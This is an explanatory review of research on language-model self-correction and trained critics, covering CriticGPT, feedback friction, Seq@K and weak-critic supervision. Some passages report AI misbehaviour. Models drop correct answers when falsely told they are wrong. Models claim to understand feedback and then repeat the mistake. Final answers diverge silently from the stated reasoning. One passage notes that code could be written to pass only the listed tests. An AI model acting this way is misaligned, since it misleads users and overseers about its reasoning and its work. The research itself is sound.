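Liu and Meng measured how often models corrected wrong answers and damaged right ones on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Repeated revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and left o4-mini unchanged, while GPT-5 and several other models lost accuracy. The models that avoided losses damaged fewer than 0.5% of their right answers. Under the break-even rule, a model that starts at 95% accuracy and corrects 10% of its errors gains only if it damages fewer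 than 0.53% of its right answers.

When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o mini to verify its answer before changing anything, its damage rate fell from 2% to 0%, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% damage rate cannot cause a loss of more than 2 points in one round, so the original loss must have accumulated over several rounds. The new prompt prevented damage but led to few corrections, because correcting errors still required a critique that found them.

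Extra material in the prompt can make a model's revisions worse. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 when it worked alone and 100 when its prompt included material that another model had written to help.

### Models that give way when told they are wrong

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* reports that versions of Resonance-8B, a model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction, gave up right answers. After each answer, the researchers sent a second message that contained no information about whether the answer was right. They also measured a fresh attempt with no memory of the first. The table gives the results after the last of three training stages, when 41.6% of first answers were right. The break-even accuracies follow from the formula above.

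| Second message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your answer above is incorrect" | 32.3% | 6.4% | 17% |
| An evaluator marked it incorrect | 30.1% | 5.8% | 16% |
| There may be an issue with it | 11.7% | 3.9% | 25% |
| Neutral request to review | 3.6% | 1.8% | 33% |
| None (fresh attempt) | 25.1% | 17.4% | 41% |

Telling the model that it was wrong would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 17% to 22% of its first answers were right, depending on the stage. The model was well above that level at all three stages, so the message lowered its accuracy. A message that only hinted at doubt also did more harm than a neutral request.

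The table also shows that if a perfect checker sent "incorrect" only after wrong answers, no right answer would be at risk, but the model would correct just 6.4% of its errors. A fresh attempt would correct 17.4%, so for this model the best use of a perfect verdict is to discard the old answer and ask again.

The design partly explains this. The model was prompted to find where its reasoning went wrong, but the chat format had removed the reasoning and left only the answer. The training data also contained few examples of revision. Before training, the model backtracked in every solution, with phrases such as "wait". Afterwards it did so in only 13% to 15% of solutions, about as often as the model whose solutions it had learned from.

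Training made the model more accurate but also more compliant. Compared with a neutral review, a verdict of "incorrect" reduced the model's accuracy by 13% after the first stage of training and by 22% after the third, which trained it to prefer right answers over wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the model never learned when to revise, though they did not test this. The result comes from one small, specialised model, and a larger one may resist false verdicts better.

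### What differs in the newer results

Self-critique has since improved the results of several reasoning models. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) applied Self-Refine to mathematics problems with four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. Of all the answers, 10.0% went from wrong to right and 1.9% from right to wrong, so accuracy rose by 8.1 points. Self-Refine corrected 17.3% of the answers that were initially wrong and made 4.5% of the initially right ones wrong.

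This doesn't necessarily mean that the models revise better than GPT-4 did in 2023. They began with only 42% of their answers right, far below the 79% at which these rates would break even. GPT-4 began at 95.5% on GSM8K. At the same two rates it would have lost 3.5 points, and it actually lost 4.0 in the first round. Differences in question difficulty could therefore explain much of the apparent contradiction between the two results.

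Better models may also make fewer errors that they can fix by reviewing their answers. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors on the test problems were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors, such as setting up the problem wrongly. Self-Refine corrected only 10.0% of GPT-5.6 Luna's wrong answers, which fits this pattern.

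*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* proposes a method that checks the solution process, and this method corrected 38.5% of Luna's wrong answers. Self-Refine's low figure therefore reflects the quality of its feedback as well as how hard the errors were to correct.

Some of the newer gains come from extra attempts. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), small open models wrote eight solutions to each problem and put each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction. A majority vote then decided the answer. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

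| Model | Vote over eight solutions | Rewriting without critiques | Rewriting with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |

The smaller model almost doubled its accuracy, but the critiques added only 2.4 points of the gain. The full method also calls the model 104 times per problem, while the vote calls it eight times. The 104 calls consist of eight for the first solutions, then three per solution in each of four rounds. A fair test of the whole method would compare it with a vote that uses a similar amount of computation.

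Models trained to reason already review their work before they answer, which leaves less for a separate critique to add. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, DeepSeek-V3, classed as a reasoning model in that benchmark, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most question sets. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* that many of these internal reviews go over the answer again without improving it.

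To change this, they trained models on the models' own critiques. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 60.2% on the 2024 AIME competition problems and from 39.4% to 45.4% on the 2025 problems. Training the same model on its own correct solutions instead raised accuracy less, to 57.9% and 40.2%. The model wrote every critique itself, but the researchers kept only those whose judgement agreed with the known answer. The method therefore relied on an answer key during training, though the model didn't need one to solve new problems later.

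## CriticGPT and other models trained to write critiques

Self-Refine and Reflexion prompt a general-purpose model for critiques. Developers can also train a model specifically to write them. Such training has made critiques more useful, but trained critics still report faults that don't exist and often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

There are three ways to test a critique. A reader can rate whether it sounds right, someone can check whether its claims are true, or a model can revise the answer and a judge can compare the two versions. A critique can pass one test and fail another. In the Game of 24, advice that sounds right can lead a model to another wrong expression, while a true remark such as "this comes to 12" may not help it find a correct one. A useless critique can also pass the third test, because the model may ignore it and still improve its answer on a second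 try.

### The gap between judging and explaining

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked whether a model that can detect that an answer is flawed can also describe the flaw. They trained each of five OpenAI models to answer questions, judge whether an answer contains a flaw, write critiques, and judge whether a critique is valid and helpful. Because the same model did all four tasks, a gap between its verdicts and its critiques could not be due to one model being stronger than another.

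The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected this to a video game. Four other tasks were artificial, such as addition and alphabetical sorting, and a program could check both the answers and the critiques.

Saunders and colleagues measure the gap by comparing how well a model's verdicts and its critiques separate good answers from poor ones. The gap is the amount by which the verdicts do better. Suppose a model writes two summaries and rates the second as flawed, but its critique of the second names no real fault. The verdict favors the first summary, but a person who relies on the critiques has no reason to prefer it.

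Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the gap in quality between their verdicts and their critiques did not clearly narrow. Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words. The gap alone does not prove this, because a model might rate a summary as flawed when it recognises a topic on which summaries usually fail, without having found any particular fault.

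The critiques still helped people. Reviewers looked for flaws in summaries, some of which another person had written to be misleading. With up to eight model critiques on screen, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether the reviewers' critiques were valid. Almost the same share were valid with help (71%) as without it (73%), so the reviewers were not simply accepting more false critiques. These figures cover critiques that a person had chosen to use, so they do not measure the accuracy of the model's critiques on their own.

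### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that reviews code. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, and the raters miss bugs. A critic could help them find these bugs, but training one from ratings raises the same problem, because a rater who cannot find a bug cannot easily tell a good critique from a bad one.

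The solution was to plant bugs:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor rates three model critiques alongside their own description.
4. A reward model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

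When a bug has been planted in the code, raters know at least one thing a good critique should mention. They agreed with each other less when they compared critiques of unmodified code. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, though the judge in that comparison was GPT-4 rather than a person.

In the main tests, contractors compared four critiques at a time without knowing who had written them. They rated whether each critique caught the known bug, missed any serious problem, or contained invented bugs or nitpicks (trivial complaints), and how helpful it was overall. They preferred model critiques to human critiques more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on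 each piece of code.

The planted bugs resemble CriticGPT's training data, so the natural bugs are the fairer test. But the natural bugs came from code in which a person had already noticed a clear problem, so the test is weak evidence of how well CriticGPT finds bugs that people overlook.

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether a version of CriticGPT could find problems that human raters had overlooked. They ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the 24% covers only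 answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the critiques may have swayed some reviewers.

### Invented bugs and longer critiques

CriticGPT invented bugs and nitpicked less often than ChatGPT, but much more often than human reviewers. Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, partly because they made more claims. Suppose each comment has a 15% chance of naming a particular real bug and a 20% chance of describing one that doesn't exist. If the comments are independent, a critique with two comments catches the real bug 28% of the time and contains an invented one 36% of the time. With five comments, the figures rise to 56% and 67%, even though each comment is as accurate as before.

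CriticGPT has a setting that controls this trade-off. During a search, the system repeatedly forces the critic to quote another part of the code and comment on it, keeping the most promising versions. It then picks the best of 28 candidate critiques by

reward-model score + b × number of comments.

Suppose one candidate has two comments and a score of 2.0, and another has five comments and a score of 1.4. With b = 0.1, the shorter one wins, 2.2 to 1.9. With b = 0.3, the longer one wins, 2.9 to 2.6. A higher b makes critiques more complete but also adds false claims. The four settings tested averaged two to five comments per critique, and the standard version of CriticGPT averages four. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT.

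Adding a human reviewer improved the trade-off. Contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and more complete than those contractors wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those contractors wrote alone. This suggests people can reject some false claims about code even when they would not have found the real bugs themselves.

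The contractors who judged the critiques came from the same pool as the reviewers who had missed many of the bugs. A description of the known bug helped them check whether a critique had caught it, but not whether the critique's other claims were true. The measured rate of invented bugs therefore depends on how well the contractors could check unfamiliar code. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether ratings made with CriticGPT's help produce a better ChatGPT, because it would have been too expensive.

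### Whether the revision improves

Newer work more often judges a critique by the revision that follows it. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to write a set of criteria for each answer. For each criterion, the models then write a score from 0 to 5, a reason, a suggested change and a revised answer. GPT-5 wrote the training examples, and the researchers kept only those where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score. GPT-5 also judged the results by scoring the original and revised answers on the same criterion.

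| Model | Improved | Unchanged | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGen, based on Qwen2.5 7B | 73.2% | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B without this training | 69.5% | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| Mistral 7B, the weakest model tested | 56.7% | 15.9% | 27.4% |

CriticGen did far better than Mistral 7B, but comparing it with Qwen2.5 7B gives a better estimate of what training added. CriticGen's rate of improved answers was 3.7 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B's, and its rate of degraded answers was 4.0 points lower. Some larger models did as well on one of these measures without that training. Ministral 3 14B improved 73.8% of answers, and Qwen2.5 32B degraded only 4.3%.

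Even the smaller gain is uncertain, because GPT-5 may rate revisions higher when they resemble its own writing and may miss errors that it passed on to CriticGen. Each score also covers only one criterion, so a revision that explains a solution more clearly but gets the final answer wrong could count as an improvement in clarity.

Du and colleagues also trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that left out parts of the critique. The full version improved 73.5% of answers, compared with 60.5% without the reason and 61.6% without the suggestion. A version that only rewrote the answer improved 62.4%. In this experiment, the reason and the suggestion therefore helped only when used together.

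A second attempt can improve an answer regardless of the critique's content. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested for this on writing tasks. They had Qwen3 8B revise the same first drafts after different kinds of feedback. The first drafts averaged 72.33 on a benchmark that uses an automatic evaluator.

| Feedback before the revision | Gain in points |
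|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A trained critic's comments on a different draft | 0.55 |
| A critique by the much larger gpt-oss-120B, not trained for this | 1.49 |
| A critic trained to write critiques that a judge rates highly | 1.90 |
| A critic trained to produce better revisions | 2.11 |
| A critic trained on the whole process | 2.78 |

Training rewarded the last critic when its critique named a real weakness, the revision followed the critique, and that weakness improved. About a third of the critic's gain would have come from revising with no critique. The rest depended on the comments fitting the draft, because revising with comments it had written for other drafts helped less than revising with none.

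The table also shows that critiques that sound better are not always more useful. A critic trained only for high ratings helped less than one trained on the whole process. In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues found that a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but the revisions improved little more on average. Using a larger model to revise with the same critiques helped much more.

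A language model, gpt-oss-120B, assigned all the rewards. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored critiques for 200 prompts and chose the same best critique as gpt-oss-120B for 89.5% of them. Three students compared writing by the original model with writing by a model trained on revisions guided by the new critic, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's writing for 42 of 50 prompts, with five ties. The students' preference supports the method as a whole, but neither check established whether each claim in the critiques was true.

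### Weak critics for stronger models

People can supervise models more capable than themselves only if weaker critics can help stronger models. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had small models criticise the answers of larger models, which then revised them. They checked the results using answer keys and fixed rules, so the grading did not depend on a model's opinion.

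On IFEval, where a program can check whether a model followed instructions, Phi-4 14B was right 61.6% of the time alone and 72.1% after critiques by a model about a quarter of its size. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 AIME problems, critiques by Qwen3 1.7B raised the number of problems Qwen3 8B solved from 43 to 45, although the critic could solve only 24 on its own.

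Jin and colleagues also report larger gains when a model has 16 attempts and needs to be right only once. They then varied the critiques. In the last three rows of the table, the model used the same critique to revise all 16 of its answers to a question.

| Critique | GPQA Diamond, 16 attempts | IFEval, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A separate critique of each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
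| One that had led to a correction | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| One chosen at random | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| One that had spoiled a right answer | 83.3% | 88.0% |

The researchers used the best and worst kinds of critique where available. On IFEval, scores rose by 10 points even with critiques chosen because they had done damage, compared with 13 points with the best ones. Most of the gain may therefore come from a second look at the instructions. The experiment did not include revision without a critique, which would have tested this.

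The quality of the critique mattered more on GPQA, but these scores are hard to interpret. A model that guessed at random among the four options would be right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, so a critique could raise the score merely by making the model try other options.

Jin and colleagues then trained the stronger models to answer as if they had read the critiques. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, so the method needed an answer key as well as a weak critic. Average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% partway through training but ended at 39.3%. Choosing the best point in training by its score on the test questions overstates the gain.

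### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Developers train some models with rewards from judge models, which critique two responses and choose the better one. The judges' training usually rewards them only for choosing correctly, so it can reinforce flawed critiques that lead to the right choice. Wang and colleagues found that many right choices came with such critiques.

They therefore added a reward for good reasons. A wrong choice earns 0 and a right choice earns 1, with a bonus if the critique's main points sufficiently match those of a human critique. GPT-5 mini does the matching. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the bonus raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.)

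As a test of the critiques themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers using either the new judge's critiques or those of a judge trained only on choices. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, 87.2% of the revised programs were correct with the new judge's critiques and 82.3% with the other judge's. The difference is only eight problems, but it does not depend on a model's rating of the critiques.

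*EnGRICH* describes a more detailed reward. A helper model learns from human critiques to list the points that a good critique of two responses should make. A second helper marks each point as covered, missing or misstated. If m points are covered, u are missing and e are misstated, the critique's score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that covers three points, misses one and misstates one scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or about 0.67. A misstated point lowers the score more than a missing one. A false claim about something not on the list does not lower it, so the formula does not directly penalise the kind of invented fault that CriticGPT produces.

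Removing this reward from the training of a 12-billion-parameter model barely changed how often it chose correctly but made its critiques considerably less reliable. On one test set, accuracy was 77.7% with the reward and 76.7% without it. Among the correct choices, 17.1% had unreliable critiques with the reward and 25.8% without it, as judged by GPT-5.5, which compared each critique with a human one. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ substantially in the quality of their critiques, and training can improve critiques without making them as dependable as the verdicts.

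### Errors that models register without stating them

Saunders and colleagues suspected that models have knowledge that their critiques leave out. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for such knowledge inside models trained to reason. They inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning and let the model continue. In one case, the reasoning carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the model's final answer was the correct $18.

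In three versions of DeepSeek-R1, 55% to 78% of runs on school mathematics problems ended with a right answer after reasoning that remained wrong. Fewer than 6% corrected the error in the reasoning. Qwen3 4B corrected the error openly more often, but 20% of its runs also reached the right answer without stating a correction. A small model that checks mathematical answers compared the results with the answer key.

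The models might have memorised the answers, or ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. The pattern persisted on newly written problems, which is evidence against memorisation. It also persisted when the researchers hid the original question or made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above", which makes it less likely that the models solved the problem from scratch.

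Models recovered much less often from their own errors. When their own reasoning on the school problems ended in a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right only about 5% to 11% of the time. A planted error may be easy to notice because the model would not normally make it. These results therefore don't mean that a model usually detects the faults its critiques fail to mention.

Phan and colleagues also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished silent recoveries from ordinary right answers. They averaged the activity in each group and called the difference between the averages a critique vector. When a model looked for mistakes in mathematical solutions, adding this vector raised by about 5 percentage points the share of faulty solutions in which it found the error, and subtracting the vector lowered that share. The models therefore were not fully using their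 ability to detect errors. But in a few tests, adding the vector also made a model more likely to report an error in a correct solution.

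## Feedback Friction and Seq@K: critics who know the answer

Even trained critics invent faults, partly because they have to work out the right answer themselves. In several experiments, researchers showed the critic the correct answer or the grading criteria. The critic's verdicts were then about as reliable as those of the exact checker in the planning tests, and the researchers could vary how much detail came with them.

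### Ten attempts with the answer key in view

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, gave models up to ten attempts at each question. Only questions that the model had got wrong went on to the next round, so feedback could never spoil a right answer. Before each new attempt, the model saw all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. The feedback came at three levels:

- a bare verdict that the answer was incorrect, with a request to try again;
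- a critique by the same model, which for this purpose saw the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution;
- a critique by a stronger model that saw the same material.

The critics had to point out wrong steps or explain how to reach the answer without revealing it. Both critics had the same prompt and information, so any difference between their results reflects their skill. Comparing a bare verdict with a critique is harder to interpret, because the critique adds both a written explanation and knowledge of the solution.

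Accuracy rose as the feedback improved. Llama-4-Maverick scored 26.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and 10.6 points higher on GPQA when it received written feedback instead of a bare verdict. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is eight problems. Its standard error is at most 12.9 points, by the calculation used for the planning tests. The gain is therefore unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is very uncertain.

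The GPQA result has a different weakness. The questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would find the right one by its fourth attempt, even if it knew no science. A gain of 10.6 points is possible only if Maverick solved at most 89.4% of the questions in ten attempts with bare verdicts. Random guessing would get 94.4% right in ten attempts (1 − 0.75¹⁰), so Maverick must have kept repeating rejected options. Part of the critiques' advantage on GPQA may therefore come from moving the model off a rejected option, which a simple program could also do.

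Jiang and colleagues tried such a program with two Llama 4 models. In each round, it sampled 25 answers, discarded any the model had already given, and picked one of the rest at random. If all 25 were repeats, it reused one. The program raised accuracy more than just increasing the randomness of the answers did, but the models still fell short of the accuracy that the feedback should have allowed.

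Informed feedback did help more than repeated independent attempts would have. Llama 3.3 answered each question 100 times without feedback, and on 122 trivia questions it was right less than 10% of the time. Ten independent attempts at that rate would solve at most 65% of them, but with feedback the model solved 75.4%. It also solved 73.1% of 360 five-digit multiplications that were equally hard for it. Neither task is multiple choice, so these gains can't come from eliminating listed options.

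### Telling a model which criteria it failed

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback on essays, law and other open-ended work as well as mathematics. Each of its 1,000 problems comes with a checklist of about ten yes/no criteria. GPT-4.1 marks each criterion, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. A model had up to five turns, either revising unaided or receiving a list of the criteria that its last answer had failed. Two of the 34 models were also tested with the whole checklist but weren't told which criteria their answers had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

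| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, whole checklist | Fifth turn, failed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | – | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | 30.1 |

Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the checklist added 44.5 points over unaided revision, and telling it which criteria it had failed added another 18.9. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gains were 43.6 and 21.5. About two thirds of the benefit therefore came from revealing the grading criteria, and a third from verdicts on the model's own answer.

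The feedback was a set of labeled Boolean verdicts. It did not explain why an answer failed or give separate advice on fixing it, and it still brought several models close to a perfect score. But the labels can be very informative. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a criterion may state part of what a good answer should contain.

When Lee and colleagues gave models only half of the criteria, the models corrected the faults named in the feedback but did much less well on the others, so the feedback did more than prompt a more careful second look at the whole answer. GPT-4.1 both supplied the feedback and marked the revisions, so a model could earn credit by adapting its answer to one of GPT-4.1's mistakes. Six experts judged 96.1% of a sample of 854 criteria appropriate, but that check did not cover the marks.

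### Critics with and without the rubric

Yen and colleagues tested the value of a critic's knowledge more directly. They evaluated 16 models with Seq@K, which gives feedback after each failed attempt, and with Pass@K, which uses independent attempts. A Seq@K score can depend on the kind of feedback as well as the model.

The two measures capture different abilities. Across 26 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the gain from four more independent attempts was almost uncorrelated with the gain from four revisions (−0.08). The uncertainty range is −0.47 to 0.31, so a moderate correlation in either direction is possible.

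The comparison of critics used 30 domain-reasoning tasks, in which the model has to apply the rules of a particular role. In one, it acts as a strength-training coach for women, and a user who plays on a men's netball team asks for a training plan. The rubric requires the model to refuse and explicitly give the user's gender as the reason. Models rarely met every criterion on such tasks, so Yen and colleagues measured criterion repair, which is the share of the first attempt's failed criteria that the best later attempt met.

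| Model | Independent retries | Bare verdict | Critic without the rubric | Critic with the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.2% | 36.9% | 26.0% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1% | 33.9% | 44.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 28.5% | 42.0% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.4% | 39.7% | 37.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 37.9% | 34.8% | 30.7% | 72.2% |
| All five | 36.5% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 73.8% |

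On average, critiques from a critic that had not seen the rubric helped no more than independent retries without feedback, so putting feedback into words is not enough to make it useful. When the critic knew what the rubric required, the same kind of feedback repaired twice as many criteria.

Without the rubric, all the critics asked probing questions. With it, the critics of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 gave direct instructions instead, so for those two models the style of the feedback changed along with the critic's knowledge. The other three models got questions in both conditions, and their repair rates still rose by 28 to 42 points with the rubric. The rubric therefore explains most of the effect, though direct instructions may have added to it.

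A high repair rate does not guarantee a finished answer. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired 77% of its failed criteria but met all the criteria on only half of the tasks. The repair rate also depends on using the rubric to pick the best later attempt, which a user without the rubric could not do. This applies to all four columns.

Labelled verdicts can provide much of the same information without a written critique. On AdvancedIF, a set of tasks with complex instructions, Yen and colleagues gave seven models the verdict on each rubric item. With this feedback, the models solved 93% to 100% of 30 tasks within five attempts, compared with 50% to 83% in five independent attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked last without feedback and tied for first with it. A language model graded these tasks, so some successes may be false accepts, which can accumulate over repeated attempts with or without feedback.

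### When a bare verdict is enough

Bare verdicts were more useful in programming. In HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, a model must write a simple function and then a harder one that builds on it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within five attempts, first for the 45 tasks from MBPP Pro and then for the 40 from HumanEval Pro.

| Model | Independent attempts | Bare verdict | Details of failed tests |
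|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 / 35.8 | 80.7 / 61.7 | 98.5 / 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 / 25.0 | 62.2 / 33.3 | 97.8 / 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 / 34.2 | 58.5 / 37.5 | 77.0 / 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 / 32.5 | 48.1 / 32.5 | 67.4 / 45.8 |

Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that its code had failed raised its score by 17 points on one benchmark and 26 on the other. Gemini 3 Flash gained 8 to 10 points, and the other two models' scores changed by at most 3.3. Yen and colleagues suggest that Sonnet could work out for itself why its code had failed. The models also saw their earlier programs, so part of the gain may come from avoiding an approach that had already failed.

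This explanation would also account for why bare verdicts work poorly in domain reasoning. A programming problem usually states what the code has to do, so a capable model can reread it and look for the fault. But the model can't find a criterion by rereading the problem if it appears only in a hidden rubric. How much a critique adds to a verdict therefore depends on what the model could have discovered alone.

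Details of the failed tests helped all four models, by 13 to 56 points more than the bare verdict did. This feedback listed at most two failed tests, each with the input, the expected output and what the code had returned. It came from running the program, so it didn't depend on a critic's judgment. But the expected outputs also give away part of the answer. A model could pass by writing code that returns those outputs for the listed inputs, although the feedback included an instruction not to. Running the final programs on tests left out of the feedback would show how often this happened.

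Comparing models without feedback can mislead a developer, because models differ in how well they use such details. On HumanEval Pro, the best and worst models were 10.8 points apart over five independent attempts and 51.7 points apart with test details. Yen and colleagues simulated a developer who picks a model after trying all four on ten tasks. Models picked by their success in five independent attempts solved 70.8% of other tasks with feedback, while those picked by their success in three attempts with feedback solved 96.8%.

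### Revisions that do not follow the feedback

Jiang and colleagues call a model's resistance to good feedback "feedback friction". In one case, Llama-4-Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. It treated the region near the centre as a half-size rectangle and answered 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2. The feedback pointed out that the region's boundaries are generally slanted lines. The model wrote that its understanding had changed, then repeated the mistake in a slightly different form and answered 1/4 again. In more than 95% of cases across the experiments, models wrote that they understood the feedback, so such statements are poor evidence that they used it.

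Another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that Claude 3.7 had not solved after ten attempts by the cause of failure. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to resistance to the feedback, depending on the question set and on whether Claude reasoned at length first. Human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels. o4-mini attributed up to 31% of the failures to the feedback itself, even though the critic had the answer. In a question about a lapsed insurance policy, for example, the critic repeatedly insisted on a legal theory that led away from the right option. These shares describe only unsolved problems, where bad feedback is probably more common than in the problems Claude solved.

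The label "resistance" also covers some cases where the critique was unhelpful. One question asked which crop began the Green Revolution, and the model chose wheat. The feedback told it to look for the specific cereal whose yields researchers had first tried to raise, but gave no fact that favoured rice, barley or millet. The model chose wheat again, so it failed to act on the verdict that wheat was wrong, but the critique had given it little else to use.

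Models resisted feedback most when they were confident. The test measured confidence with semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing. At low entropy, feedback corrected almost none of the wrong answers, while at high entropy it corrected 40% to 80%. This is partly to be expected, because the model produced the repeated answers after reading the feedback, so low entropy sometimes just means that it kept giving the old answer. A different measure, the probability that the model had assigned to its first answer, predicted accuracy well but improvement poorly.

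Yen and colleagues checked 842 revisions against the feedback and found that 44% satisfied every request, 34% satisfied some and 22% satisfied none. Those that satisfied none almost never passed. Claude Sonnet independently labelled a sample of the revisions and agreed with the main judge on 80% of them. Agreement was lowest on domain reasoning.

In programming, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were exact copies of its previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one task, the tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`. The problem statement had left out this name by mistake, but the feedback showed it. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on its second attempt. Qwen's explanation mentioned the mismatch on the fourth attempt, but its code kept the old name, and it failed all five attempts.

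Other revisions fixed one fault and broke something that had passed before. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast against 18 requirements. The numbers of the requirements that it failed changed like this:

| Attempt | Failed requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 8, 11, 16 |
| 2 | 8, 11, 16 |
| 3 | 4, 16 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 |

On the last attempt, GPT-5.2 corrected its one remaining failure but broke requirement 11, which it had met in the two previous attempts. That requirement was to leave content with serious ethical problems unrepaired, but the new version offered rewrites. Feedback that lists only current failures omits the requirements a model must continue to meet. Models broke requirements they had previously met more often on tasks with many criteria than in programming.

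Uptake also depends on how a system stores the history. When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 6.1 points in domain reasoning. Success hardly changed on AdvancedIF or in programming.

### Explaining the mistake or leaking the answer

A critic with the answer key can explain a mistake or give away the answer. For the puzzle with 4, 4, 6 and 8, "add before you multiply" is an explanation, while "(8 − 6 + 4) × 4" is the answer. If informed critiques help mainly by leaking answers, their success is weak evidence of how well models learn from criticism.

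In the Feedback Friction experiments, a program searched each critique for the answer and replaced it with a placeholder. It masked the letter of the correct option, every accepted spelling of a trivia answer, and the final number in a calculation. For multiplication it also masked the partial products. Otherwise a critique of an answer to 19,365 × 12,534 could list 77,460, 580,950, 9,682,500, 38,730,000 and 193,650,000, and the model would only have to add them up.

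Masking prevents a model from copying the answer but leaves the solution steps visible, and in some tasks those steps give the answer. "Subtract 6 from 8, add 4, then multiply by 4" solves the puzzle without containing the expression that a program would look for. The placeholder can also be a clue. If a critique names options A, C and D but masks the remaining one, the right answer must be B.

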